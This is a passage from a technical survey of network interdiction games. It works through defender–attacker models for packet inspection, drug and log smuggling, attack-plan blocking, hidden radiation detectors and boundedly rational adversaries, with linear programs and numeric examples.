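| General-sum, one program per combination | 3 sources, 3 targets | over 3 minutes |
| Zero-sum, one program | 5 sources, 4 targets | about 30 seconds |
| Zero-sum, greedy | 200 sources, 20 targets, 2,000 nodes | about 50 hours |

An online solver's limit on file size stopped the tests of the exact methods, so these methods might have handled somewhat larger problems on other software. The greedy method adds inspection in small steps wherever it helps most against the intruder's current best attack. With steps of 1 percent of a node's traffic, its losses on 50 small networks with two sources and two targets exceeded those of the general-sum plan by an average of less than 10 percent of the targets' total value.

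In the paper's worked example, one inspection point with 3 units of traffic covers the route to a target worth 6, and another with 5 units covers the routes to a target worth 2. The defender can inspect 6 units in all. Vaněk and colleagues report that the intruder gives up entirely only when the penalty exceeds 1.2.

With the example's figures, a penalty of 1 is enough to make either attack unprofitable. The defender can inspect 86 percent of the traffic at the point protecting the valuable target and 68 percent at the other, which uses 5.98 units. An attack on the valuable target then gains 0.84 on average but incurs 0.86 in penalties, and an attack on the other target gains 0.64 but incurs 0.68. The published plan loses 0.858 at this penalty, so the solver probably stopped at a plan that was only locally optimal, a risk the paper mentions.

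Under the zero-sum plan for the same network, the defender inspects about 92 and 65 percent. Comparing the two plans shows what the defender gains by knowing the penalty and risks by relying on it.

| Plan | Loss if the penalty is 1 | Loss if the intruder ignores penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 0 | 1.48 |
| Zero-sum | 0.71 | 1.17 |

### Smugglers who need to make a profit

Washburn compares a zero-sum and a non-zero-sum model. In the zero-sum model, insurgents plant roadside bombs, and an army sends teams to clear them. Both sides count only lethal hits on convoys. If traffic levels are fixed, the army's best allocation of its teams doesn't depend on how many bombs the insurgents have, and the army loses nothing if the insurgents learn the allocation.

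Traders in drugs or illegally cut logs want a profit. If a trader buys at price $c$ and sells at price $C$, shipping pays only if more than the fraction $r=c/C$ gets through. Finding the cheapest way to hold every route to that fraction is still a min-max problem. Suppose that spending $x_k$ on arc $k$ lets the fraction $e^{-(\mu_k+\lambda_kx_k)}$ pass. Taking logarithms, as in the model of nuclear smuggling, turns this into a shortest-path problem:

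$$\min\sum x_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i\le u_j+\mu_k+\lambda_kx_k\ \text{ for every arc } k \text{ from } i \text{ to } j,\qquad u_t=0,\quad u_s\ge-\ln r,\quad x_k\ge0.$$

If the goods sell for four times their purchase price, every route needs a length of at least $\ln4\approx1.39$. With $\mu=0$ and $\lambda=1$ per million dollars, reaching that length costs about 1.39 million dollars for a single route and twice as much for two separate routes.

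Successful interdiction also makes the goods scarcer, which raises $C$ and makes shipping profitable again. Washburn assumes that the price is proportional to $Q^{-\beta}$, where $Q$ is the quantity reaching the market, and suggests $\beta=0.5$ for cocaine in the United States. With that value, the trader's most profitable shipment is proportional to the fraction that gets through. Stopping half of each shipment halves the amount shipped and cuts deliveries to a quarter, but the trader still makes a profit, so no finite budget ends the trade in this model.

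To decide how much to spend, Washburn considers an agency that sells the logs it seizes and keeps the money. The payoffs are now two separate profits:

$$u_{\text{trader}}=Q\,\bigl(rC(Q)-c\bigr),\qquad u_{\text{agency}}=(1-r)\,Q\,C(Q)-X,$$

where $r$ is now the fraction that the agency lets through and $X$ is its budget. In an example with one arc, the agency's profit is highest when it lets half the goods through. It then earns about 30 billion dollars and the trader about 15 billion.

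Washburn calls this a Nash equilibrium, but the calculation lets the trader adjust $Q$ to each value of $r$, so this is a leader-follower solution with the agency as leader. If the trader had already fixed $Q$, the agency would gain by seizing more. It limits seizures only because heavier ones would shrink the trade that funds it, so an agency funded this way has to be able to commit to limiting its seizures.

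### Attackers with goals of their own

In Letchford and Vorobeychik's model of plan interdiction, an attacker chooses a sequence of actions, such as forging an identity card, breaking into a building and starting a computer from a disc, to reach goals such as altering a website. Each action has a cost, requires certain conditions and changes others. The defender moves first and pays to block some of the actions. Each side assigns its own value to each goal and counts only its own costs.

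A network of all possible situations would double in size with every added condition, so the model never writes it out. An integer program instead builds a feasible plan for the attacker alongside the defender's choices. To make that plan a best response, it includes a constraint for every other plan $p$:

$$u_{\text{attacker}}\;\ge\;U(p)-Z\,\delta_p.$$

Here $U(p)$ is what the attacker would earn from plan $p$, $Z$ is a large constant, and $\delta_p=1$ if the defender has blocked some action in $p$. The attacker must therefore earn at least as much as any unblocked plan would give.

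The algorithm adds attack plans as needed because there are too many to include at once, much as Benders decomposition adds flows. It solves the program with the plans found so far, computes the attacker's best response among all plans to the proposed defence, and adds that plan if the attacker would prefer it to those already included. Suppose phishing earns an attacker 7 and costs the defender 6, while a break-in earns 5 and costs the defender 10. Blocking either costs the defender 4.

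| Round | Plans included | Blocked | Predicted attack and total loss | Real attack and total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing | None, 0 | Phishing, 6 |
| 2 | Phishing | Phishing | None, 4 | Break-in, 14 |
| 3 | Phishing, break-in | Nothing | Phishing, 6 | Phishing, 6 |

The best defence here is to block nothing. Blocking the attacker's favourite plan would push him to a more harmful one, and blocking both would cost 8. Until the last round, the program underestimates the defender's loss, because it assigns the attacker whichever remaining option is best for the defender.

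Letchford and Vorobeychik prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even if each protection blocks only one action. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes NP and the class $\Sigma_2^p$ of the three-level games described earlier. The problem is hard partly because a plan may need an enormous number of steps. The integer program avoids this by fixing the number of time steps in advance.

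The tests used problems from a 2006 planning competition, with 46 to 490 possible actions and up to 27 goals. Finding the attacker's exact best plan in every round was too slow for most of these problems. When a fast heuristic planner was used instead, all but one of the problems took between 10 and 100 seconds. An exact planner still has to confirm the final answer, because the heuristic may miss an attacker's plan that would change it.

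The earlier finding that ties made a negligible difference is weaker than it appears. To find the best defence when ties go against the defender, Letchford and Vorobeychik run another program after the main algorithm stops, which searches the attacker's equally good plans for the one that hurts the defender most. If that plan is worse for the defender than expected, the algorithm adds it and resumes. In the tests, this took hardly any extra time.

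However, the defender's loss at each goal in these tests equalled the attacker's gain, and only the costs were separate. If two plans tie for the attacker, the harm they do to the defender can therefore differ only by the difference in their costs to the attacker. Ties could matter much more if the two sides valued the goals differently, as the model allows.

The method also handles some uncertainty. If an action succeeds with probability $P$ and the attacker can keep trying, the analyst divides its cost by $P$, since the attacker needs $1/P$ attempts on average. If the defender doesn't know the attacker's capabilities, the program includes a copy of the plan for each type of attacker. Memory ran short quickly, so the tests with up to nine types covered only the four smallest problems. On three of those, treating all the types as one gave almost as good a defence.

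### Targets that fail together

The last section's linear programs for interdependent targets assume that security at other targets doesn't affect how far an attack spreads. Letchford and Vorobeychik cite airline baggage as a case where the assumption is reasonable, because airlines rarely screen bags again when passengers change planes. It would be wrong for an organisation with strong firewalls between its departments.

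Simulating the spread of failures and solving all the linear programs took less than an hour on a map of the internet with 6,474 networks and 13,233 links. Knowing which links exist is harder. In tests on random networks with 100 nodes and about 100 links, Letchford and Vorobeychik gave every unlinked pair a 1 percent chance of actually having a link, which adds nearly 50 links on average. This error raised the defender's losses sharply when failures crossed a link half the time, but hardly mattered when they crossed it a tenth of the time.

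### Hidden detectors and mistaken beliefs

Two players can know different things and still have opposite payoffs. Nehme models a border where a smuggler can see some radiation detectors but not others. The interdictor installs the visible detectors first, and the two sides then play a simultaneous game over the hidden ones. The smuggler doesn't know where the hidden detectors are, but he knows the probability of each placement. Both players judge each outcome by the same chance of evasion, so the game is zero-sum.

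Nehme shows that the hidden part is easy if all detectors cost the same and can go only at one country's border. In the earlier example with three checkpoints, the best position for one visible detector left an overall evasion probability of 0.60. Suppose the detector is hidden and its position changes from day to day. Let $x_j$ be the probability that it is at checkpoint $j$, $p_\omega$ the probability of smuggler $\omega$, and $r_{\omega j}$ his chance of evasion there without a detector. The linear program is

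$$\min\sum_\omega p_\omega v_\omega\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_\omega\ge r_{\omega j}(1-x_j),\qquad \sum_j x_j=1,\quad x_j\ge0.$$

The solution puts the detector at A on 26 percent of days, at B on 16 percent and at C on 58 percent, and reduces the evasion probability to about 0.45. Hiding a detector never hurts the interdictor in a zero-sum game, although Nehme points out that secrecy can hurt a defender in a general-sum game.

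The payoffs are no longer opposite when the players disagree about the network. Suppose $h(y,x)$ is the smuggler's real chance of evasion on route $x$ under plan $y$, and $\hat h(y,x)$ is the chance he believes he has. He chooses $x$ to maximise $\hat h$, while the interdictor wants $h$ to be small. The payoffs $-h$ and $\hat h$ don't add up to zero, and the route that looks safest to the smuggler may not be the worst one for the interdictor.

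| Road | Real chance of evasion | Smuggler's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Coast | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| South | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose the interdictor can close one road and the smuggler can see which one is closed. An interdictor who assumes that the smuggler knows the real figures closes the north road. The smuggler takes the coast road, as he would have done anyway, and gets through with probability 0.6. An interdictor who knows the smuggler's estimates closes the coast road instead. The smuggler then moves to the south road, where his probability of getting through is only 0.2. But if he has meanwhile learned the truth about the north road, he takes that road and gets through with probability 0.9.

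Halil Bayrak and Matthew Bailey published a shortest-path model with this kind of disagreement in 2008. Kelly Sullivan, Cole Smith and David Morton later studied it for border security, and Javier Salmerón studied deception by an interdictor. A game with decoys stays zero-sum if smugglers know what share of the visible detectors are fake, because they can allow for it. If they mistake every decoy for a real detector, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the interdictor has to predict how they will act on that false belief.

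If the interdictor follows a plan made for the zero-sum game, the user's mistaken beliefs can't raise the expected flow above the calculated value. In *Optimal Interdiction of Illegal Network Flow*, Guo, An and colleagues computed random checkpoint schedules for the border between the United States and Mexico, where smugglers maximise the amount of drugs that gets through and police minimise it. They solved networks of up to 60 junctions with more than 40 possible checkpoints. They then let the smugglers misjudge the probability of each checkpoint plan by up to 20 percent, and the schedules still performed better than three simple rules for dividing the checkpoints' time.

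### Smugglers who don't always pick the best route

People often choose a route that is good but not the best, because they are in a hurry or misjudge small differences. Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, borrow a formula from transport research. If $U(\tau)$ is the adversary's total payoff along path $\tau$, he takes it with probability

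$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{U(\tau)/\mu}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{U(\tau')/\mu}}.$$

When $\mu$ is close to zero, the adversary almost always takes the best path, and when $\mu$ is very large, he chooses a path nearly at random. The defender chooses how often to guard each critical node and has a separate payoff for each one that the adversary crosses.

Suppose two routes remain open. The first is worth 2 to the adversary and causes 2 units of harm, and the second is worth 1 and causes 10. A perfectly rational adversary takes the first. With $\mu=0.25$ he takes the second about 2 percent of the time, and the expected harm is 2.1. With $\mu=1$ he takes it 27 percent of the time, and the expected harm is 4.2. A defender who relies on steering the adversary therefore needs to estimate both $\mu$ and the adversary's payoffs.

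The sum in the formula covers every path, but the defender can calculate it without listing them. Let $Z_s$ be the sum over all paths from node $s$ to the destination, and $v_s$ the adversary's payoff for visiting $s$. Then

$$Z_s=e^{v_s/\mu}\sum_{s'}Z_{s'},$$

where $s'$ runs over the nodes that he can reach next. One linear equation per node replaces the list of paths, and similar equations show how the defender's payoff changes with each guard probability. The defender can improve its plan step by step, but it may get stuck at a plan that only small changes can't improve.

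To reduce this risk, Mai and colleagues first solve a simpler problem in which the adversary crosses exactly one critical node. A change of variables makes each step of that problem convex, so a local optimum is also the global one. They then improve this solution on the full network. On random networks of 20 to 100 nodes, the direct method achieved 94 to almost 100 percent of this two-stage method's payoff, and every run took less than five minutes.

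They also prove a bound on how far the simpler problem's solution can fall short. The bound is useful if the adversary seldom crosses more than one critical node, for example because these nodes are far apart. It is of little use for the test results, because 80 percent of the nodes were critical and most pairs of nodes were linked, so nearly all paths crossed several critical nodes. The tests also used random payoffs, so they don't show how well the formula predicts what real smugglers do.

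### When a separate estimate is worth using

An analyst who has estimated the other side's payoffs can compare how much the general-sum plan reduces the loss if the estimate is right with how much it increases the loss if the estimate is wrong. In the packet-inspection example, the deterrence plan reduces the defender's loss by 0.71 if the intruder fears the penalty and increases it by 0.31 if he doesn't. The plan is better on average if the defender thinks there is at least a 31 percent chance that the penalty matters, so even a rough estimate is worth using in this example.

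The convoy example is very different. A user who ignores attack costs sends 3/105 of the supplies by the upper road and loses at most 2.91 to a single attack. Relying on the estimated attack cost of 100 cuts the harm to 0.06. But if the true cost is 99, the interdictor attacks the upper road and the harm is about 100. The user should rely on the estimate without a margin for error only if the chance of such an error is below 3 percent.

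A margin changes this calculation. The user can plan for the lowest attack cost it considers plausible.

| Lowest attack cost allowed for | Share sent by the upper road | Harm if the real cost is at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the zero-sum plan) | 3% | 2.91 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.49 |
| 90 | 89% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.06 |

Allowing for a cost of 90 instead of 100 protects against any error of up to 10 percent. It adds only 0.29 to the harm, so most of the benefit of knowing the interdictor's costs remains.

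The user also needs to know how many attacks to expect. Okamoto and colleagues show that a user who plans for one attack and faces two suffers harm of about 100. The user can avoid this by sending just under 98.04 percent of the supplies by the upper road, instead of just under 98.10 percent, which makes an attack there unprofitable even for an interdictor who can make two. The harm stays at about 0.06 in either case. The user would have to check for this error separately, because the plan for one attack doesn't show how close it is to failing.
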